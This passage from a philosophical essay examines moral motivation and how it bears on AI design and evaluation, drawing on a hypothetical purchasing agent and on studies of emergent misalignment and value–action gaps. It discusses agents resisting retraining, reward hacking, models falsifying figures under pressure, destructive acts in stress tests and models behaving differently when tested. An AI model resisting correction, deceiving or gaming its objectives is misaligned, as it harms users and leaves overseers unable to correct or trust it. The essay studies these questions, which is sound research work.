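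2. If externalism is true, her new judgment doesn't bring this motivation with it, so the motivation must come from a desire she already had.
3. It can't come from her earlier de re desires, because those were for the things she now rejects.
4. So she must have had a de dicto desire to do whatever is right, and she wants to vote for the social democrats only as a way of satisfying it.
5. But good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends. Caring only about doing what is right is "a fetish or moral vice".
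6. So externalism gives a false picture of good people.

Smith supports the fifth step with an example from Bernard Williams. A man can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. If he needs to think that she is his wife and also that morality permits him to save her, he has "one thought too many". Carbonell illustrates the worry with two driving cases. If a country switched to driving on the left, drivers would change sides only because the rule had changed, and nobody would mind that they didn't care about driving on the left for its own sake. But we expect a driver who hits an animal to care about the animal.

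On Smith's own account, if the voter is rational, her new judgment gives her a direct desire to vote for the social democrats. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, reports Alexander Miller's objection that this account has no advantage over externalism if it only repeats that moral judgments motivate by definition.

### Can a good person care about rightness too?

Many externalists answer that good people have both kinds of motive. *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic* (Zhang 2021) describes David Copp's example of Dena, who cares directly about the well-being of her friends and family and then acquires a desire to do whatever is right. This added desire does not seem to make her a worse person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that when someone judges that she ought to help, a desire to be moral can lead her to want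 to help, and this second desire may later operate independently. For example, a woman might start visiting a lonely neighbour because she thinks she should, and keep visiting because she has grown fond of him.

The fourth step is also doubtful. Copp suggests that a good person may be disposed to directly want whatever she comes to believe is right. Dreier developed this into a model of a "morally suggestible" person, who resembles the machine with a built-in rule that raises an act's score whenever its world model classifies the act as right. But a suggestible person who doesn't know what is right acquires no new desire, so Dreier prefers a model in which she has a second-order desire, a desire to desire what is right. That desire gives her a motive to find out what is right, but when she acts, she is moved by direct concern for the people involved.

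A de dicto desire to do what is right sometimes even seems admirable. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, imagines a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband and indifferent to his feelings. She meets someone charming at a party, but she thinks an affair would be wrong, and her standing desire to do what is right stops her. He also imagines a father who knows that his son is a murderer and will be executed if reported to the police. The father judges that he ought to report him, and does. Nobody should demand that he also want his son's death for its own sake.

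Lillehammer points out that the story of the drowning wife is poor evidence about the voter, because the husband never changes his mind. Carbonell thinks the story doesn't even show that the second thought is always unwelcome. The wife may want her husband to stop deliberating only because she is drowning. If he could reach her only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, she might well want him to ask whether that was permissible.

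Zhang defends Smith with R. Jay Wallace's broader definition of a fetish, on which fetishizing something means giving it interest and attention it doesn't deserve. Bob, who has an erotic attachment to his shoe collection, is a fetishist even if he also cares about other things. In the same way, Zhang argues, Dena is a fetishist because rightness itself isn't worth pursuing, whatever else she cares about. This answers the reply that good people can have both motives, but it depends on the claim that rightness doesn't deserve our attention. The thought that an affair would be wrong was all that stopped Lillehammer's tired wife, so it seems odd to say she gave it more attention than it deserved. Smith's argument therefore probably refutes only an externalist who thinks good people care about nothing except rightness.

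### Which motive earns credit?

Philosophers have a related disagreement about when someone deserves praise for acting rightly. *What is moral fetishism?* explains that Kant held an act to be praiseworthy when the agent does it from duty, because it is right. The rival view, which has recently become more popular, is that the agent must respond to whatever makes the act right, such as the fact that it relieves someone's pain.

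Bosco describes how Nomy Arpaly defended the rival view in 2002. A Nazi soldier might help a slave escape because he thinks that doing so will serve his cause and that serving it is good. He does the right thing out of a desire to do good, but he deserves no praise for it. By contrast, most readers admire Huckleberry Finn for helping an escaped slave even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

Kantians can answer that sympathy is unreliable. A man who always helps people in tears will comfort a bereaved neighbour, but he will also help a weeping thief hide stolen medicine. When he does the right thing, he is partly lucky. A desire to do what is right removes this luck, but only for people who, unlike the Nazi soldier, know what is right.

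A company that wants a safe AI needs to know how each motive fails, but it doesn't need to settle who deserves praise. These examples are a good guide to the failures. De dicto motivation fails when the agent has a false view of what is right, while de re motivation fails when the agent's direct concerns leave out something that matters.

### An AI that is 70% sure

Suppose the purchasing agent can work out which suppliers are close to bankruptcy and demand the largest discounts from them. It knows all the facts, including how much hardship this causes. It is 70% confident that the practice is morally harmless, because the suppliers are free to refuse, and 30% confident that it is gravely wrong, because it exploits people who can't afford to refuse.

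Let the saving on each deal be worth 10 points to the agent. A de dicto agent might subtract 100 points for doing something gravely wrong, multiplied by the probability that it would be doing so:

10 − (0.3 × 100) = −20

It therefore refrains. A de re agent instead subtracts points for the hardship. If its designers made it care a little about hardship, it might subtract 4, leaving a score of +6, and go ahead. If they made it care a lot, it might subtract 25, leaving −15, and refrain.

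Now suppose the agent hears an argument that changes its mind. The table shows what happens if its confidence that the practice is gravely wrong falls to 5% or rises to 90%.

| Confidence that it is gravely wrong | De dicto agent | De re agent, cares a little | De re agent, cares a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −20, refrains | +6, goes ahead | −15, refrains |
| 5% | +5, goes ahead | +6, goes ahead | −15, refrains |
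| 90% | −80, refrains | +6, goes ahead | −15, refrains |

The de dicto agent goes ahead whenever its confidence that the practice is gravely wrong is below 10%. This is what we want if good arguments persuade it. But if the practice is gravely wrong and a bad argument has lowered its confidence to 5%, it will squeeze every struggling supplier it can find. Anyone who wants it to behave badly can also make it do so by persuading it that behaving badly is right.

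Nobody can corrupt the de re agents with moral arguments, because their confidence about right and wrong doesn't appear in their sums. If the designers chose the larger penalty, and the practice is wrong, the agent refrains whatever anyone tells it. If they chose the smaller one, the agent goes ahead even when it is 90% confident that it is doing something gravely wrong. (A strong internalist would say that this last agent is confident only that people call the practice wrong.)

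A desire to do what is right also doesn't settle how to act under uncertainty. An agent could follow whichever moral view it thinks most likely, and would then go ahead at 30%. The designers would have to choose between this rule and the one in the table, or leave the agent to work out which is right.

### Who corrects the mistake?

The two kinds of agent also differ in how much they value learning the truth. When there is a 30% chance that the practice is wrong, the de dicto agent refrains and gets 0. Finding out for certain would give it a 70% chance of learning that the practice is harmless and gaining 10 points, so the answer is worth up to 7 points per deal to this agent. The answer is worth nothing to either de re agent, since it would act the same way regardless.

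Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, uses a similar difference to argue that good people must have some de dicto motivation. A moral belief is underived if the believer doesn't think it depends entirely on some other moral principle. Suppose someone thinks we ought to respect human rights only because this makes people happier. If he learns that it doesn't, his concern for happiness gives him a motive to think again. But if he thinks we ought to respect rights whatever the effects, it is harder to say why he would question that belief. Aboodi's answer is that he wants to act rightly, whatever that involves. Good people sometimes need to re-examine such beliefs, for instance when people they respect disagree, or when they learn that they acquired a belief unreliably.

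An AI might often be in that last position, because its moral beliefs come from training that its developers may have gotten wrong. A de re agent that cares about suppliers' incomes can correct a factual mistake, such as thinking that late payment does them no harm. But if its developers forgot to make it care about suppliers' privacy, nothing it cares about gives it a reason to notice the omission.

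An agent that aims at the things that make acts right (a de re agent) may not need to notice its own moral mistakes if people can retrain it. But unless it also cares about being open to correction, it will usually have a reason to resist retraining, just as a paperclip maximiser has a reason to keep its goal. An agent that aims at what is right as such (a de dicto agent) would welcome retraining that it expected to improve its moral judgment. It would resist retraining that it thought would make its judgment worse, which is a serious problem if the agent is wrong and its developers are right.

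Carbonell thinks the two motives can work together, with a general desire to do what is right regulating our more direct concerns. This might help an agent that subtracts points from a deal's score both for hardship to suppliers and for the chance that the deal is gravely wrong. If the agent cares a lot about hardship, but a bad argument has lowered its confidence that the practice is wrong to 5%, the score is 10 − 25 − 5 = −20, and its direct concern is enough to make it refuse. If it cares too little about hardship but is 30% confident that the practice is wrong, the score is 10 − 4 − 30 = −24, and it refuses because of its moral doubts. It goes ahead only when both safeguards are weak, with a score of 10 − 4 − 5 = +1. However, it will sometimes refuse acceptable deals, partly because it may count the same hardship twice, once directly and once as a reason to think the deal wrong.

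### Bostrom's moral-rightness goal

In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered giving a superintelligence the goal of doing whatever is morally right. As Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) describes the idea, people have failed to work out what is objectively right, but a superintelligence might succeed and should then adopt the answer as its own values. Its designers would give it a de dicto goal, since they don't know what is right either. If the machine did adopt the answer as its own values, it might acquire de re motives as well, much as Svavarsdóttir describes in people.

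The proposal is attractive because the designers' moral mistakes wouldn't become permanent. But it assumes that there is an objective morality to find. Häggström is inclined to think there isn't, and suggests telling the machine to shut itself down, or do something harmless, if it reaches the same conclusion.

Bostrom mainly worries that the machine might succeed in doing what is right, because if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, a moral superintelligence might kill us. Häggström adds the possibility that every sentient being's life contains more suffering than pleasure, even if that being says it is happy. A machine that followed hedonistic utilitarianism would then try to exterminate all sentient life, because on that theory an empty universe is better than one with more suffering than pleasure. Unlike the de dicto agent in the table, which was dangerous when it was wrong about morality,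 this machine would be dangerous even if its moral theory was correct.

Bostrom admits that anyone who prefers his compromise, in which humans keep the Milky Way, doesn't put acting permissibly above everything else, but he thinks they can still give morality great weight. Häggström doubts this. The other galaxies' fate is the same either way, so the choice concerns only the Milky Way. Keeping it for ourselves might mean 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings there instead of 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that would be a far greater wrong than anything people have done, and pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

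But Häggström shares Bostrom's preference, and most readers will too. This preference shows that they want an AI to have more than de dicto motivation. They want it to care directly about human beings as well, and to keep caring about them even if it finds a sound argument that it shouldn't.

A developer writing instructions for a model can ask it to aim both at what is right as such and at the things that make acts right. An instruction to tell suppliers the truth names something that makes acts right, while an instruction to do whatever is ethical leaves the model to work out what that is. The model's motives will depend on how it is trained on these instructions.

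### Measuring how much an agent will give up

It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour why it does the right thing. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) proposed testing whether the agent still does it when doing so becomes harder or less rewarding. Suppose a man volunteers for a charity, and we suspect he only wants to impress his date. We could send the date to work somewhere else, or make his shifts longer, and see whether he keeps coming. Someone who helps for moral reasons should be less sensitive to these changes. But a man who never changes his habits would also keep coming, so we need to check that he does respond to similar changes when nothing moral is at stake.

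Mao and colleagues tried part of this test on simple agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated orchard. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat all of it. A short agent could digest only yellow fruit, couldn't reach the trees, and succeeded only 30% of the time when picking from shrubs. The tall agent couldn't tell the colours apart, so the short one had to show it which fruit to pick by trying and failing to pick it. The researchers widened the desert between the red and yellow fruit so that the tall agent, which couldn't eat while crossing it, gave up more eating time to help.

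They gave the tall agent a reason to help by changing its reward. Leaving out some smoothing over time, the formula was

own reward − β × (own reward − the short agent's reward)

The penalty applied only when the tall agent was ahead. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert grew, the 0.75 agent consistently helped more than the 0.5 agent, and the 0.25 agent stopped helping.

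The formula shows why we should expect this order. Suppose the tall agent gives up x units of reward so that the short agent gains 1. It loses x directly, but the gap shrinks by x + 1, which is worth β(x + 1) to it. Helping therefore pays if x is less than β / (1 − β), which is 3 for the first agent, 1 for the second and 1/3 for the third. (The smoothing means that these exact limits don't apply to the experiment.)

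Mao and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether the agents had anything like moral cognition, because they hadn't tested a morally neutral behaviour. The agents might just have been inflexible, and the researchers thought they would probably have behaved the same with the short agent gone. Even with that control, the test would measure how strong a motive is, not what it is a motive for. A de dicto agent that was sure it ought to help and a de re agent that cared about its partner could both cross a very wide desert. It is also unclear whether these agents cared about their partner, since part of the penalty would also disappear if the tall agent ate less.

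### Acting from a principle

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, offer a more general account of acting for the right reasons. They start from John Rawls's view that persons can act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Rawls contrasted such people with those who comply only while it suits them and would defect if the balance of power changed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that acting from principles depends on a robust commitment, meaning that the agent would keep to the principles in a wide range of circumstances, including when breaking them would serve its interests. An AI could have such a commitment without feeling anything, though they don't think any current system has the capacities that Rawls required of persons.

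Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that this would be easier to test in a machine than in a person. Researchers could put the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it stood by the same principles. They could also intervene on a model's internal states to find out which considerations affect its decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave differently in it.

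Robustness is a better criterion than a single good act, but it may not be enough. They think several mechanisms could produce it, including software that monitors an agent and blocks any action that breaks the principles. A man who behaves justly only because a guard stops him whenever he tries to cheat doesn't act from justice, however reliable the guard is. They could answer that the software is part of the AI, whereas the guard isn't part of the man. But that would mean a system could act from justice even though the part that makes its plans keeps trying to cheat.

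Their proposed vote also changes what serves the system's interests, but not what it thinks is right, so an agent with either kind of moral motive could pass. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would have to change an agent's moral judgment separately from its beliefs about everything else. The table gives three ways to try this with the purchasing agent.

| What changes | De re agent | De dicto agent |
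|---|---|---|
| It learns that a practice hurts suppliers more than it thought, but still judges the practice permissible | Becomes more reluctant | Stays the same |
| An adviser it trusts convinces it that a practice is wrong, without saying why | Stays the same | Becomes more reluctant |
| It can pay to find out whether a practice is wrong | Pays nothing | Pays, if the answer might change what it does |

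An agent with both motives would respond in all three cases. An agent that had merely learned to please whoever advises it might also respond, especially in the second case. To check, researchers could have the same adviser say that the practice is unpopular but not wrong. If the agent became just as reluctant, it would probably be responding to disapproval rather than wrongness.

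## Do these theories constrain how trained systems behave?

Before a company lets the purchasing agent negotiate alone, it will want to know whether the agent is likely to lie to suppliers. Internalists say that anyone who judges deception wrong has some motive to avoid it. Whether this helps the company predict what the agent will do depends on whether the claim is conceptual or causal. "Widows have lost a spouse" is a conceptual claim. We can use it to decide which women to call widows, but not to predict what will happen to any of them. "Losing a spouse raises the risk of illness" is a causal claim that could turn out to be false, and an insurer could use it to predict how many widows will fall ill.

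Strong internalism is a claim about which agents count as making moral judgments, so it doesn't predict what agents will do. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 purchasing agents that all say deception is wrong and explain why. When offered honest and dishonest deals at the same price, 80 favour the honest ones and 20 choose at random. An externalist can say that all 100 judge deception wrong and that 80 have a motive to avoid it. A strong internalist says that at most 80 judge it wrong, and that every agent that does so has the motive. If the laboratory trains another 100 agents in the same way, both philosophers should expect about 20 to be indifferent. They can also agree about what is happening inside each agent and whether retraining would help. They disagree only about whether to call the indifferent agents' state a moral judgment.

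Strong internalism would yield predictions if we added a way to identify moral judgments without referring to motivation. An internalist might claim, for example, that any system that can apply a moral argument to new cases is making moral judgments. She would then have to predict that no such system is indifferent, and the 20 agents might be counterexamples. But she could give up the added claim and keep her internalism, so experiments on machines are unlikely to refute it.

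### Theories that make predictions

Some of the other theories do make causal claims. If Nagel is right that a belief can produce a desire without depending on an earlier desire, some agents should acquire a motive to be honest just by coming to believe that deception is wrong. Humeans predict instead that the new motive will appear only if the agent already had a desire that connects the belief to action, and that it won't appear if an engineer removes that desire first. Externalists who explain moral motivation by a standing desire to be moral make the same prediction about that desire.

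Smith's view also suggests that, if reasoning tends to make an agent's attitudes more coherent, an agent that stops to reason should act more in line with what it judges best. None of these predictions follows from internalism or externalism alone.

### Railton's hypothesis

In 2020, Peter Railton made the bolder causal suggestion, quoted by Dung, that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to features that bear on what is true and learning to respond to features that bear on what is right. If neither ability develops fully without the other, engineers who train a generally intelligent system would tend to get one that also responds to moral features. They couldn't easily remove this responsiveness without damaging the system's ability to solve other problems. Railton claims only that moral responsiveness might come with general intelligence by default, not that every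 superintelligence must be moral.

To bargain well, the purchasing agent has to notice what a supplier needs, what he expects and how far he trusts it. These are some of the things that make it wrong to deceive him, but a good con man notices them too and deceives him anyway. Railton's hypothesis is therefore reassuring only if "responding" to a moral feature includes being moved by it.

Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have both cognitive and moral deficits. This only weakly supports the reassuring version, because a third problem might cause both kinds of deficit, and abilities that depend on each other in a human brain might be separable in a neural network.

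### Can training attach any goal to any skill?

Against the idea that intelligence brings good goals with it, Dung appeals to how engineers build AI systems. In outline:

1. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward, and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can.
2. They can choose more or less any reward, provided the system receives it often enough to learn from.
3. The reward determines the system's final goal.
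4. So in these systems, skill and final goals are independent.

Programs trained to play video games often find a way to score points without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. They are skilled at pursuing a goal that nobody would think worth having.

The third step is doubtful because reward strengthens whatever behaviour produced it, and several goals might have produced the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards the purchasing agent for low prices, and during training the lowest price always comes from the largest supplier. The agent might learn to seek low prices or to seek large suppliers, and we couldn't tell which until a small supplier made the best offer. Dung counts a goal as a pattern in a system's behaviour, but the pattern that earned reward in training may not continue afterwards.

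This caveat doesn't favour either side. A developer who rewards honesty can't assume that the agent will come to value it, and a developer who rewards only low prices can't rule out that the agent will develop some concern for suppliers, as Railton's hypothesis might lead us to expect.

Dung also leaves open whether an arbitrary reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of real problems, and the two arguments conflict mainly on this point. A program that goes in circles to collect points has a narrow skill, so it isn't a counterexample to a hypothesis about general intelligence. Language models are more general, but they learn from human writing before anyone rewards them, so they aren't evidence of what reward alone would produce.

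### Values on a questionnaire

Researchers have compared what language models say about morality with what they do, but several of these studies don't really test behavior. In 2024 Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now long out of date, a questionnaire about abstract values. They then asked the models to rate concrete acts, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon. Each model was reasonably consistent within each set of questions, but its ratings of the acts didn't fit the values it had endorsed. The researchers call this hypocrisy. But rating someone else's act is another judgment, so the study tests whether the models' moral judgments are consistent with each other.

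Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria. Each model then chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores ran from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. The second figure sounds worse than it is, since GPT-4o-mini's statement and choice conflicted in only 15.5% of cases. (The scale is an F1 score, which can be low even when most pairs match if one answer is much more common than the other.)

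In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, complete a questionnaire about ten values and then choose among possible responses to each of 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. The correlation between how highly the models rated a value and how often they chose responses that expressed it was only 0.32, but it was also only 0.41 for the 47 people whose answers the researchers kept. If the models' low correlation shows that their values are insincere, the human correlation supports nearly the same conclusion about people.

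It probably shows neither. Some of these values, such as creativity and achievement, aren't especially moral, and a general value usually doesn't settle what to do. A woman may care far more about honesty than thrift and still make thrifty choices more often than honest ones, because she shops every day and is rarely tempted to lie.

### Judging an act and then doing it

A better test has a model judge a particular act and then decide whether to do it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran such a test on small open models in *Principled Under Pressure*. In one scenario, Dana, who works in a hospital office, enters the average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus that pays for three jobs if the figure is below 30. In one conversation, the model reads about Dana and says which option is right. In a separate one, it reads "You are Dana" and picks an option.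 Ai2's OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

A model might act differently just because the question addresses it as "you", or because it reasons before judging but has to act at once. So each scenario has a twin that leaves out the bonus or other pressure. The effect of pressure is then

(A − J) − (A′ − J′)

where A and J are the probabilities that the model picks the wrong option when acting and when judging, and A′ and J′ are the same probabilities in the twin. Reblitz-Richardson selected 136 scenarios in which OLMo-3's judgment was stable and it often picked the wrong option when acting. There, the effect was (0.44 − 0.26) − (0.28 − 0.16) = 0.06, or 0.054 before rounding.

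By a cruder count, in 19% of these scenarios and 10% of their twins, OLMo-3 usually did what it had judged wrong. The selection favoured scenarios in which the model misbehaved, so 19% is not a fair estimate of how often it acts against its judgment in general.

The next table covers a larger set of 586 scenarios, chosen without regard to how the models behaved. Here the models judged and acted without reasoning first. The last column shows how far each model moved towards the wrong option when instructed to choose it.

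| Model | Effect of pressure (percentage points) | Effect of a direct order (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.8 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 | 61.5 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.1 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.8 | 51.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.1 | 50.1 |

Pressure had an effect reliably above zero only in OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1, and the effect was small. The comparison between Llama-3.1 and Tulu 3 is more informative because both started as the same network, which Meta and Ai2 then trained further in different ways. Pressure created a gap between judgment and conduct only in Meta's version, Llama-3.1. Both versions began with whatever the network had learned about right and wrong from predicting text, so later training determined whether pressure made conduct diverge from judgment.

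Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this happens because the later training teaches a model to pursue whatever goal its situation gives it. The model that acts as Dana takes on the goal of winning the bonus, while the model that judges her reads the same sentence without taking on that goal. If so, a Humean could say that the two share a belief but differ in what they want.

Reasoning about what was at stake before acting also reduced the probability of the wrong option. Compared with restating the situation, it did so by about 28% in OLMo-3 and 70% in Llama-3.1, on the scenarios selected for each model. This fits the prediction suggested by Smith's view, but the evidence is mixed. According to Reblitz-Richardson, Rakshit and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning first did not by itself bring models' actions into line with their stated values.

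It is also unclear what the reasoning made the models respond to. In another 264 scenarios, obeying a written approval rule would let someone absent suffer a loss, which the model could prevent only by openly breaking the rule. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the person in 140 of 258 usable cases without reasoning, and in 65 after reasoning. This model, at least, seems to have moved towards following the stated rule even when obeying it allowed harm. That fits the inverted-commas reading, though some people sincerely think that one ought to follow such rules.

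These are one researcher's results on models far smaller than the leading ones, so we can infer little about current systems from the percentages. The finding that later training can create or prevent a gap is more likely to hold for those systems, but it needs testing on larger models.

According to Reblitz-Richardson, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) describes leading models that acknowledged in their reasoning that an act was an ethical violation and then did it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes similar stress tests in hypothetical companies, where models that did well on tests of moral judgment acted destructively when their goals conflicted. These tests deliberately create strong temptations, so they show what those models could do rather than how often they would do it, and newer models may behave differently. But the verdict and the act come from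 a single train of reasoning, so it is harder to attribute them to different characters, as one could with the scrupulous accountant and the crooked salesman.

### Does bad training change judgment and conduct together?

If a model's moral judgments and its conduct are closely connected, training that changes one should tend to change the other. Researchers can look for this in emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

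In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. The table gives averages over the three sizes. Harmfulness and stated intentions are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst. The moral questionnaire is scored from −0.5 to 0.5. A negative score means that a model's answers lean towards the original model's moral outlook, and a positive score means that they lean the opposite way.

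| Measure | Original | Wrong trivia | Then corrected | Insecure code | Then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated harmful intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Moral questionnaire | −0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

Training on wrong trivia answers made the models' conduct, stated intentions and moral opinions all worse. Training on insecure code also made their conduct worse, but their questionnaire answers moved slightly further towards the original outlook. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that some of the questions are ambiguous, so this shift may be noise.

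Retraining the models on correct trivia answers had a more worrying result. Their stated intentions almost returned to normal, but their answers remained much more harmful than they had been at the start. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which counts only the worst of ten answers to each question. Still, a developer who checked only the stated intentions would have thought the models were nearly repaired.

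The trivia result, in which training a model to get facts wrong also damaged its moral conduct, may not support Railton. The model may simply have learned to play a malicious character, who would naturally give false answers and harmful advice. Railton also needs the converse, that removing moral responsiveness damages general ability. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the usual tests of emergent misalignment can confuse bad behaviour with lost ability, so those tests can't show whether this is true.

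Other models give harmful answers without describing themselves as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples. All the resulting models gave harmful answers. Those trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice said in at least 96% of trials that they resembled a misaligned AI rather than an aligned one. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. The model trained on insecure code picked out its own harmful answers only 14% of the time when shown them beside an alternative, compared with 97% for its harmless ones.

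The models that called themselves aligned may not have classified their own conduct as harmful, so they are not clear examples of amoralists. They are more like a rude man who thinks he is polite. To identify an amoralist, the researchers would have to show that a model condemns the kind of advice it gives.

They would also need to compare each judgment with the specific behaviour it concerns, which a single misalignment score does not allow. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with similar overall scores often misbehaved in different ways. A model's score might rise because it has started flattering its users, even though it is as honest about prices as before. Its judgment about deception would then be the wrong one to compare with the change.

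### What a gap or a match would mean

Nearly all the gaps in these studies are compatible with strong internalism. OLMo-3 entered the false figure when a bonus and three jobs depended on it, so it may have had a motive to be honest that was outweighed. The twins remove the incentive, so they are a better test for a complete lack of motivation. In the twins of its selected scenarios, OLMo-3 still picked the wrong option 28% of the time, compared with about 33% for choosing at random among three options. But the selection favoured scenarios in which it tended to misbehave, so this result can't show that it had no motive elsewhere.

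If a model turned out to be wholly indifferent to its moral judgments, philosophers would disagree about it as they do about the purchasing agent. Internalists who make the link between judgment and motivation conditional on rationality would also want to know whether reasoning brought the model's motivation into line with its judgments. Psychological-normality internalists would have trouble with Llama-3.1 and Tulu 3, because the two share a network and it is unclear whose training should set the standard of normality for it.

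A match between the purchasing agent's judgments and its conduct would also do little to show which theory is right, since its developer might have trained the two separately. Even if judgments and conduct always change together, an externalist can explain this by a desire that training happened to produce.

To test that explanation, researchers could look inside the network for a separate state that connects the two, and remove it. If the agent still condemned deception but became indifferent to it, the Humean description would seem right for that agent. If they could not remove the reluctance without also destroying the verdict, the agent might have something like a besire. In a preliminary result on a related question, Weckauff and colleagues report that the internal patterns linked to harmful behaviour and to self-assessment were nearly independent in each of their models. Describing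 oneself as harmful is not the same as judging an act wrong, so this result does not test the link between moral judgment and motive.

### Could training make the link necessary?

Even a perfect trained link between moral judgment and motivation would not show that internalism is true. Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent that becomes reluctant whenever it judges a deal wrong, and no test ever finds an exception. The agent must be motivated by its judgments in the sense that its network makes any other result impossible. A car's headlights can be wired in the same way to come on whenever the engine starts, but the manufacturer could have wired them differently, since starting an engine doesn't require turning on the lights. Similarly, unless internalism is true for some independent reason, the developer could have trained a network that reached the same verdicts and was indifferent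 to them.

Railton's hypothesis, if correct, would support a stronger kind of necessity. Perhaps no network could learn to recognise deception in all its forms without also becoming reluctant to deceive. That would be very important for safety, but it would be a fact about how networks learn. An externalist could accept it and still say that we can coherently imagine a different kind of mind that recognises deception and doesn't care.

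Most internalists would also want more than a reliable mechanism, as Sparks does when he denies that a reward function is a moral judgment. They think a motive is part of judging an act wrong, whatever mechanism the judge has.

Tresan's version of internalism is easier to satisfy. Since it concerns only which beliefs we call moral judgments, it doesn't matter whether the motivation came from evolution, a good upbringing or a developer's reward. The trained agent's belief could therefore count as a moral judgment. But if a later round of training on costs removed the reluctance and left the belief intact, that same belief would no longer count as one.
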